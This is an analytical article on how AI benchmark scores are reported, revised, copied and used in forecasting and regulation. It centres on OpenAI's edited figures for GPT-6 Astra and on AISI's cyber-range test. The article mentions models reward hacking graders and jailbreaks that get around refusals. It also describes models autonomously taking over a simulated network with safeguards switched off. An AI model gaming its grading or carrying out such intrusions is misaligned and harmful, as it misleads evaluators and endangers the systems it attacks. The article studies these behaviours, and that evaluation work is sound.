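| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

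All the FrontierMath scores in the post match whole numbers of problems out of 41, to within rounding, so one problem is probably worth 2.4 points. If so, Fable 5.1 went from 36 solved problems to 32, then to 34, and back to 36, while Astra stayed at 40 (97.6%). The post has no note on where the Fable 5.1 score came from, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI reran the model, switched to another source or corrected a typing error. The Filipino version of OpenAI's post also lists 90.2% for the older Fable 5, where the English version lists 87.8%.

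Of the eight changed figures that Forlini names, four made Astra look better against other models: its own lower hallucination rate, the two lower FrontierMath scores, and a rise from 57.7% to 57.9% in its coding score. The other four helped its competitors or its predecessor. Sol improved on hallucinations and ExploitBench, and on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. TNW judged that the pattern of edits "runs mostly one way", in Astra's favour. The largest edit, a drop of nearly ten points for Fable 5.1, did favour Astra, but the number of edits was evenly split.

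By the next evening OpenAI had undone or reduced the biggest changes in Astra's favour, but the two HealthBench increases for Anthropic's models remained. According to Forlini, OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, but it explains in a footnote that it ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional itself. It had therefore raised its own measurements of a rival's models, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to make itself look good.

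### Noise, corrections and missing details

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimate of the performance available to users. OpenAI first blamed the post's withdrawal on a software bug, then on an internet outage. It later would not say why it had withdrawn the post, but said the reason had nothing to do with the benchmarks.

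Noise can explain why two runs give different scores, but not why a company replaces one score with the other. Keeping the better one would inflate scores, as it does with private variants on Arena. Forlini reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised this possibility. They said that a company can rerun evaluations under different conditions very quickly and that doing so is "better for their marketing", but they did not show that OpenAI had done this.

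Their criticism of the documentation is easier to check. They found that the system card, which should explain the tests, had "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark and did not give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether noise explains the drop from 4.2% to 2%. If each run had 100 items, the 2.2-point gap would be about 0.9 standard errors, well within chance. With 1,000 items, it would be nearly three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. When OpenAI changed the figures back, both matched the originals to the decimal, so it probably restored the earlier results instead of running the test a third time.

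It is also hard to tell which test produced the 4.2%. In the launch post, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination" evaluation, which counts a model's misleading claims about what it can do. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead covers factual errors, tested on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged. A reader who looked up "hallucinations" in the card could easily mistake that test for the one in the launch post.

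OpenAI's two explanations of Sol's ExploitBench scores are difficult to reconcile. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. But the later version of the post blames the 5.5% on the 300-turn limit, which customers using maximum effort would not face. The 5.5% is the better guide to what customers get if only the reasoning level was wrong, but it is too low if only the turn limit was wrong. Both may have been wrong, in which case neither score describes a product that OpenAI sold.

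The test is also small, with 20 software flaws. OpenAI does not state the number of attempts in its description of the test, but the scores are consistent with ten attempts at each flaw, which would mean 11 successes in one run and 23 in the other.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the edits. He told Forlini that the checkpoint, configuration, harness and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed about a test whenever they revise a score.

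OpenAI already does some of this in the system card's dated change log. On 22 September, OpenAI recorded that it had revised Astra's HealthBench results to correct a misconfiguration. The card now gives Astra's HealthBench Professional score as 64.7%, up from 63.4% in the launch post, and its lead over Sol as 4.2 points, up from 2.9. The log gives the reason for the change but not the old scores. A reader who saw only the launch post would not know that the 63.4% came from a faulty set-up.

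In a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6%, but in the published post it was 99.9%. ARC Prize had measured the first score at max effort and the second at high effort, with the same harness, so OpenAI had evidently switched to reporting the best result at any effort level. Readers can trace this change only because ARC Prize published every run.

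### Artificial Analysis rebuilds its index

OpenAI's launch table also includes scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and names the version, 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that version with 4.2 the day after the launch, then moved to 4.3 three days later. The models' scores fell by 8 to 14 points.

| Model | Version 4.1.1, in OpenAI's table | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
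| Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the leading models had almost no room left to improve. It added a test of long office projects and a test with questions about long PDF documents, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. It also corrected answer keys in a test of long-text reasoning, and changed the grading of a coding test so that slow but correct programs would no longer fail. In version 4.3, it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a banking support test with an office automation test.

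These changes widened Astra's lead over Sol from 0.3 points on version 4.1.1 to 4 on version 4.2 and 6 on version 4.3. Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounts for almost a third of the six-point lead, since it has 10% of the weight and Astra beat Sol on it by 19.2 points. TNW reports that Astra had done worse than Sol on the banking test, so removing it probably helped Astra too, but that test had only 5% of the weight.

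The revisions lifted a newly launched model from well behind Fable 5.1 to a tie with it, so their timing might look suspicious. Artificial Analysis says it had planned the changes for months and held them back to keep the index stable during recent launches. Its harder tests also lowered every model's score, including Astra's. Because it numbers the versions and lists what changed, a reader can find out why Astra went from 61.2 to 53. Someone who sees the two scores without version numbers would think the model had become much worse.

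The new index also provides an outside check on one of OpenAI's edited scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra and 52.0% for Fable 5.1, a lead of 7.1 points. OpenAI's table lists 57.9% and 55.8%, a lead of 2.1 points. The edit to the launch post raised Astra's score by only 0.2 points, from 57.7% to 57.9%.

### How often basic settings are missing

The launch post is a single document, and it has more footnotes than most. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues studied incomplete records on a much larger scale. For *Evaluation Cards*, a proposed reporting format, they combined scores from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers into one database, which held about 102,000 results in June 2026. They then used software to check whether each record contained the settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, it checked only for the temperature and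 the maximum output length. For agents, it also checked for the evaluation's plan and limits.

For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 4,975 of 5,079 results (98%) lacked at least one of the two basic settings. Across all benchmarks, the share was 96.5%. No record of an agent test included the plan or the limits. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a model's score on the same benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

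These figures describe the database, and the original sources may be more complete. A developer might give the temperature in an appendix that the collecting software never read. The zero for developers is especially uncertain because many of their scores appear in launch tables, with the details elsewhere. Some records also have no setting to report, because temperature and output length don't matter in likelihood scoring.

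The 5,079 results cover 401 models, or about 13 results per model, probably because many evaluators list a separate score for each subject. One incomplete record can therefore count many times. But a record needs only two settings to pass the check, even if it leaves out the system prompt or the snapshot, so the 104 complete MMLU-Pro results may not be repeatable.

Missing settings matter more when different evaluators report different scores for the same model. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which at least two organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, which the threshold does not take into account, and others may come from records matched by mistake. For example, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on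 MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models, but the published records do not let a reader rule out a difference in set-up.

### Scores copied from other reports

A developer comparing its new model with older ones can rerun the older models or copy their published scores. Copying takes less work and is the only option when the developer can't access an older model, but the published scores may come from a different set-up than the one used for the new model.

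Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined how often developers copy comparison scores and how often they rerun the compared models themselves. The study drew 40 technical reports at random from 64 eligible reports on open-weight models, published between 2020 and 2026. In 22 of the 40, the developers had copied some or all of the comparison scores. For another 11, the study does not record whether scores were copied, so the true number may be higher. In eight of the 40, the developers had rerun all the compared models under one set-up. Mistral, for example, used its own evaluation software to rerun every model it compared with Mistral 7B.

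Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the reports and recorded a quotation for each answer. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements, and software confirmed that the quotations appeared in the reports. No person has checked whether the models interpreted the quotations correctly. The first two models agreed for 82% of the 40 reports on whether the report had copied scores, and Grok 4.7 decided the other seven or so.

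Sampling error is a smaller problem, because the sample includes 40 of the 64 reports. If the coding is right, the share of all 64 with copied scores is probably between 45% and 65%. The study excludes models whose documentation linked to no paper, and those models are likely to have poorer records. Practice may be improving slightly. Nine of the 14 reports from 2020 to 2023 had copied scores, compared with 13 of the 26 since then, but a difference this small could be chance.

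Türkoğlu did not study whether the copied scores were wrong. A copied score can be valid if the set-ups match, and a rerun can still favour the developer's own model. The study also leaves out closed models such as Astra.

OpenAI's launch table for Astra mixes both methods, and footnotes give the source of some copied scores. According to one footnote, the ExploitGym scores listed under Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came from the less restricted Mythos. The table gives 28.4% for Fable 5. A customer who tested Fable 5 would probably get a much lower score, because Anthropic's filters flagged nearly all of the model's attempts on ExploitBench, a similar benchmark.

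### What "verified" means on a leaderboard

Some sites, including Hugging Face, use a badge to show readers which leaderboard scores they can trust. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company VIDRAFT claimed that none of 1,108 rows on 44 official Hugging Face leaderboards had the status "verified". VIDRAFT's own FINAL-Bench entries were in first place on 11 of these leaderboards.

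According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a score gets the badge only if someone runs the evaluation on Hugging Face's own computing service, using a program called Inspect, and attaches the resulting cryptographic token to the score. An independent test run on another company's computers would not qualify, however good it was. So even if VIDRAFT's count is right, it shows only that nobody on those leaderboards had used this procedure, which is part of a feature that Hugging Face still calls a work in progress. Outsiders may have checked the scores in other ways.

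The documentation contains no count of verified results, so the figure of zero comes only from VIDRAFT's audit. The claim is believable, partly because it covers VIDRAFT's own entries. The audit's other main finding is more favourable to the company, since all 11 of its leading entries had notes on how it had measured the score, compared with 17 of the 33 from other organisations.

Hugging Face's rules make such gaps likely. Submitters must supply only the dataset, the task and the score. The date, the source and notes on the set-up are optional, but the notes can change how a reader should interpret a ranking. VIDRAFT's score of 100% on the 2026 AIME came from a majority vote among 16 answers, and the same model averaged 98.75% without voting. The runner-up scored 97.7%. If that was an average over single answers, comparing the two models without voting reduces VIDRAFT's lead from 2.3 points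 to about one.

"Verified" also means different things on different sites. EvalEval, the coalition behind *Evaluation Cards*, says that Hugging Face's leaderboards combine developers' own scores with scores that anyone else submits. EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark* says that a checkmark on the coalition's own site means an organisation submitted its results through its official account. This protects readers against scores invented in a company's name, but the company may still have made a mistake in the test.

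### Following one copied score to its origin

Opus 5's Intelligence Index score of 63.1 is one of the easiest in OpenAI's launch table to trace. The row gives the index's name and version, which lead to a 6 August announcement. There, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduces version 4.1.1, a small update with new grading models, and gives Opus 5 a score of 63. OpenAI therefore appears to have copied the score correctly, and it came from an independent evaluator with no part in the Astra launch.

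The next step is to find out how Artificial Analysis ran the test, but its methodology page now describes version 5.0.1, which has a different set of nine benchmarks. The page lists general settings, including a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another, and up to 30 retries when a request fails. A reader cannot assume that all of these current settings applied to Opus 5 in August.

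Even with the old settings, an outsider could not reproduce the whole score, because about a fifth of the index's weight was then on tests with private questions or answers. Artificial Analysis reasonably keeps these private to stop developers from training on them, but readers can't trace those results beyond its own records and have to trust that it ran and graded the tests properly.

A reader cannot trace Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score back any further than the launch table. OpenAI published three different values in two days and gave no source for any of them. A matching figure might appear on Epoch AI's site or in an Anthropic announcement, but a match would not prove that OpenAI took the score from there.

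## How do untraceable scores distort forecasts of AI progress?

Untraceable scores distort forecasts most when a test's set-up changes at the same time as the model, because forecasters can mistake the effect of the new set-up for progress. On ARC-AGI-3, mixing two harnesses makes the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra look about three times as large on a scale that forecasters often use. Random errors do less harm, since forecasters can average them out over many tests.

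The simplest forecast extends a line through past scores. Because a single benchmark usually becomes too easy within a year or so, researchers also combine many benchmarks into one long scale. Organisers of forecasting contests use published scores to decide whose prediction was right.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

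score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. These values are fitted to reproduce all the known scores as closely as possible. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks.

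Using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 at high effort. Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a capability of about 4.4 units, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

The formula used by Ho and colleagues has no term for the test set-up, so if a better harness raises a model's score, it counts much of the increase as an improvement in the model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the harness and the computing power used. Epoch AI's own runs had consistent set-ups, but the scores from other sources generally came from different harnesses for different models.

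The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 13 that Epoch AI runs itself, 32 with scores from external leaderboards and 14 with scores reported by developers. For each model and benchmark, the index uses the highest score across effort levels and hosting companies. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but the highest of several results is partly luck, and recent models benefit more because they offer more settings.

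Epoch AI's database gives a source for every score but often lacks the prompt or temperature, because benchmark owners don't report them. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and could not determine the exact cause of the gap. The index now uses only Epoch AI's runs for GPQA, which avoids the need to choose between such figures.

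Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI says it reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report unflattering scores too. The 14 benchmarks that still rely on developers' scores are mostly old ones, such as MMLU and GSM8K. Capability estimates for 2023 models probably depend on these benchmarks more than estimates for recent models do. Any inflation in those scores would therefore raise the start of the trend and make progress look slower.

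When a benchmark changes, Epoch AI can estimate the new version's difficulty separately. For FrontierMath, it uses only the corrected version's score if a model has been tested on both, and otherwise adjusts the old score for the known errors. Artificial Analysis instead combines its tests with fixed weights, so forecasters can only measure a trend within one version of its index.

A single misleading score moves a model's ECI less when the model has taken more tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. If ARC-AGI were the only test, the gap between the o3 that OpenAI previewed (76%) and the one it released (53%) would change the model's ECI by about five points. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. If the model had taken 20 equally informative tests, the same error would move its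 ECI by about a quarter of a point.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks the models can complete. It estimates how long a human expert takes on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

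METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the evaluation set-up. METR tries several harnesses on a small set of tasks, chooses a suitable one for the model, and then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the grading instead of doing the task. The page also lists dated additions and corrections.

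The harness has varied over the period the trend covers. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes an earlier version of the method, in which most models ran in a single METR harness. If the newer practice of choosing a harness for each model raised horizons by 25%, it would add about a third of a doubling. With horizons doubling every four months, that is five or six weeks of apparent progress, which matters little over several years.

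A correction can also change the trend without any new tests. METR (2026) reported in March that it had fixed a mistake in regularization, a penalty used when fitting the curves. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, which made growth look slower. If horizons had doubled six times in 24 months, cutting the last horizon by 20% and leaving the first unchanged would raise the doubling time from 4 months to 4.2.

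A shortage of hard tasks is a bigger problem. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and it described even its expanded set as nearly saturated in a progress report for February 2026 (METR, 2026). At that point the estimate depends on a few long tasks, so a fault in one of them or too low a token limit can change it substantially.

Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the ECI's 59 benchmarks, so an error in METR's results could affect both the index and METR's own trend. Forecasters sometimes overlook this overlap and treat agreement between the two as confirmation from independent measures.

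### When a new harness arrives with a new model

Forecasters often convert a score p to log-odds before fitting a line:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, the ECI formula becomes a straight line, α(C − D), so a steady rise in capability produces a steady rise in log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6.

ARC Prize tested Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 only in its standard harness, but tested Astra both in that harness and in an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning. The size of the apparent advance depends on which Astra score a forecaster uses.

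| Earlier score | Step to Astra in the standard harness, 62.7% | Step to Astra with the adapter, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, 30.2% | 1.4 | 7.7 |

A forecaster who follows OpenAI's models would see about three times as much progress with the mixed comparison. One who follows the best score from any company would start from Opus 5 and see more than five times as much.

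These figures are only illustrative, because an ARC-AGI-3 score depends partly on the number of moves and is not a success rate. Log-odds also exaggerate small differences near 100%. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, a difference of 2.7 in log-odds. Chance could explain this difference, yet it is nearly as large as Astra's lead over Sol in the standard harness.

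The table also does not show that the harness caused two-thirds of the advance. A rough calculation from Sol's public-game scores suggests that it would have scored about 22% on the same games with OpenAI's settings, and the step from there to Astra's 99.9% would still be 8.2. Two fair comparisons can give very different results, 3.0 in one harness and 8.2 in the other, so a forecaster should fit a separate line for each harness. Epoch AI does not currently use ARC-AGI-3 in the ECI, so the mixed comparison has not affected the index.

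### Noise shrinks with more data, but bias may not

Suppose each score has a typical random error of three points. Averaging four independent scores reduces the error to 1.5 points, and averaging 36 reduces it to half a point. But if every score is three points too high because developers report their best of several runs, the average of 36 scores is also three points too high.

A constant bias still leaves the slope of a trend intact, because it moves every point up by the same amount. For a line fitted by ordinary least squares,

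average fitted slope = true slope + covariance(date, bias) / variance(date)

If the bias doesn't change with the date, the covariance is zero and the slope of the line is unaffected. The line is still too high, so a forecast of when models will reach a given capability is too early. With progress of 0.55 units a year, a constant bias of 0.1 units would make the predicted date about two months too early.

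The slope changes if the bias grows over time. Suppose forecasters have evenly spaced scores from T years, and halfway through, developers adopt a more generous method that adds B units to every later score. The fitted slope is then too high by 1.5 × B/T. Over two years, a bias of 0.1 units would raise the estimated rate from 0.55 to about 0.63 units a year. This error would disappear if the new method stayed in use and forecasters fitted only the later scores.

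Whether a bias is constant also depends on the scale. Adding five percentage points raises a score of 50% by 0.2 in log-odds, but a score of 90% by 0.75. If companies always overstated their scores by five points, the trend in log-odds would seem to speed up as models approached the top of a benchmark. To correct for a method that inflates scores relative to another, forecasters therefore need scores from both methods at several levels of ability, not one average difference.

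### Has progress accelerated?

Claims that AI progress is accelerating are especially vulnerable because they depend on a change in the rate of progress rather than the rate itself. Ho and colleagues tested their own detection method on simulated data in which progress was steady, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. With moderate noise, the method could detect a real doubling of the pace within two or three months, but they recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

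In the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI later found a similar 90% acceleration in the ECI, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

Reasoning models also changed how evaluators ran the tests, since these models write much more before answering and come with several effort levels. Their higher scores reflect a real gain in what AI can do, because developers trained the models to use the extra computation well. But the higher scores don't mean that customers got the same gain at the old price, or that a fixed amount of computation became that much more productive.

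Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts and no tools. Better tools may have contributed to the acceleration on the other three, but one benchmark is too little evidence to establish that.

A more recent claim relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR considered AI assistance a probable cause of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can do little to check this explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

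### Settling a forecasting question

A forecaster who fits a trend can show a range of estimates, but a forecasting contest must settle on a single answer. Suppose the question were whether an AI model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before the end of 2026. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with an adapter, while the best score in the standard harness was Fable 5.2's 81.2%. On those results, the answer would be yes only if adapters counted.

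Two forecasters could agree about the technology and still give very different probabilities because they read a forecasting question differently. Their average would not be a useful forecast of either outcome. A better question would name the harness and the leaderboard, and state whether the developer may choose the effort level.

A forecasting question would also need a date for reading the score and a rule for corrections. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave its hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again, all within two days. A question that asked whether the published rate was below 3% could have had either answer, depending on when someone checked. The ECI has a subtler version of this problem. Epoch AI refits all the models together when it adds data, so a model near a threshold can cross it without anyone retesting it. Saving a copy of the source on the deadline would preserve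 what it contained, but the question would still have to specify whether later corrections count.

### Public scores can understate the frontier

Forecasters can also underestimate progress. A weak harness may hide an ability that a model already has, as ARC Prize's standard harness partly did with Sol. When evaluators later fix the harness, the next model seems to have gained the ability suddenly.

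Public scores also omit models that companies have not released. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, presents internal data from Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the AECI scores for three internal models, which are compared below with Claude models released in the same months.

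| Month in 2026 | Released model | Internal model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1, 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5, 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2, 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

From August to November, the released models gained 4.8 points and the internal ones gained 10.5. A constant delay between building and releasing models wouldn't change the trend's slope, but the gap grew here, so a trend based only on public models would have missed more than half of the internal gain. The data cover only three pairs of models, all chosen by one company, so the gap may not keep growing. But the lag was already substantial, since the September internal model outscored the model Anthropic released in November. At the pace of public releases from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the 6.9-point gap represents about three and a half months of progress.

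The data are less suitable for comparing companies. Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at public ones, so the difference in settings may account for some of Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra.

Publication delays have a similar effect for independent tests. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and came from an early snapshot. A forecaster who used the publication date would place those abilities almost seven weeks too late.

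### Errors in estimates of training compute

Some forecasters track what goes into a model as well as its scores. A common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Companies usually keep this figure secret, so outsiders estimate it from chips, prices and other clues.

Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point and added that some models used considerably less. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so public estimates for other companies may not be too high.

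*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, raised the disclosure's implications for monitoring AI development. Vladimir Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Opus 4.x took 3 × 10^26 operations on computing power equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In a reply, Nesov said the true figure might be about 25,000 chips. Nesov now thinks Anthropic may have used a more precise number format, in which each chip does fewer operations per second. Nesov also pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, to have used more than 10^26.

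Such errors affect estimates of algorithmic progress, which measure how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues used the relationship

C = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b represents the quality of the algorithms. If an estimate of compute is too high, the calculation gives compute too much credit and makes b too low. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though results from different model families ranged from no improvement to 50-fold.

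Suppose a forecaster obtains the same sixfold figure from two years of data, but has overestimated the newest models' compute threefold and estimated the oldest models' compute correctly. The corrected rate is 6 × √3, or about tenfold a year. If the forecaster had overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the rate would still be sixfold, but the estimated compute needed for any given capability would be too high. At that rate, a fourfold overestimate would make a developer with a fixed computing budget appear about nine months further from matching the model than it was.

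Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. It doesn't depend on an evaluation harness or on guesses about compute, but it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning afterwards. In the figures reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but o3 scores higher on AECI, 149 against 137. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

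## What do safety rules and regulators need to know about a score?

A regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know what it can do when skilled people try to get the most out of it with the safeguards off, while a buyer needs to know what the product does in ordinary use. Both need to see the test conditions, because a model can get a perfect score in one kind of test and refuse the same work in the other. The EU's code of practice covers much of this information, but developers send most of it to officials, not the public. California requires only summaries, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

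### Why a danger threshold needs its own test

A danger threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

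This definition concerns ability, so evaluators switch the safeguards off. Tests of the public product would mostly record refusals, and a model could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. The hidden ability still matters because someone may get around the safeguards or steal the weights, or the developer may give some customers a less restricted version. Just before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features.

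OpenAI's launch post for Astra shows how a score reported without its test conditions can mislead both buyers and officials. The post opens with a score of 100% on ExploitBench. Much further down, OpenAI explains that it ran this test without production safeguards, and that the launched version refuses to write demonstration exploits. A security firm that read only the opening might buy the product for work it refuses to do. An official who tried the public product and saw only refusals might wrongly conclude that the model can't write exploits.

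A score of 100% mainly shows a regulator that the test had become too easy to measure the model's limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside company's tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" category.

Safeguards can also change how two models compare. OpenAI measured how often its models caused harm in computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, with and without Auto-review, a safeguard in Codex.

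| Internal computer-use safety test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without Auto-review | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| With Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% |

Sol's rate was nine times Astra's without the Auto-review safeguard and 2.4 times Astra's with it. The rates with the safeguard are more useful to a company choosing a model for Codex, while those without it are more useful to an official worried about developers who build the model into their own software, where Auto-review may be missing. OpenAI's table gives rivals' scores only without the safeguard, so it does not show how their products compare with Codex.

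### The AI Security Institute's test of Astra

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports the results of a cybersecurity test and describes the test's conditions unusually well. The models had to gain control of the research systems in a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

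GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this network was probably at least 78%. If the runs were independent, a model with a 78% success rate would succeed on all 12 only about 5% of the time, and a model with a lower rate would do so even less often. The same calculation gives 76% for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded on all 11 of its runs. But all the runs took place on one network, so they provide much less evidence about how often the models would succeed on others.

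*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) bases its headline on the quickest of 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Anyone estimating the cost of an attack should start from the median, since nobody can know in advance which run will be the quickest.

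*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of the caveats in AISI's technical report, and *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) adds others. These caveats don't all support the same conclusion.

| Test condition | Probable effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Raised it, compared with the public version |
| No security team watching or responding | Raised it, compared with a well-defended company |
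| More starting access than planned | Raised it, compared with an attack from outside |
| Some Windows protections switched off | Raised it |
| No internet access | Probably lowered it |
| No human guidance, and a harness and budget that could be improved | Lowered it, compared with a skilled attacker's use of the model |
| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Could have done either |

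A configuration mistake gave the models the extra starting access. They had no login credentials, but they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines. The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once inside a network than of whether they can get in. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

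According to Thesis9, the institute says the results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' abilities, since more money or a better harness could produce better results. But it would be wrong to treat 12 out of 12 as a floor for attacks on real companies, because alert defenders could make the success rate much lower.

### What the test shows about the released product

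The institute says its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public deployment. A policymaker can infer that the tested model had the ability, and that the public's protection depends heavily on the safeguards. The success rate does not measure how often a member of the public could get the released model to do the same. The institute also says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. They fit the second part of OpenAI's definition, which covers new attacks on well-protected targets.

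That requires a separate test of the safeguards. In an account of its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for Sol. These figures cover the models' own refusals, and OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse.

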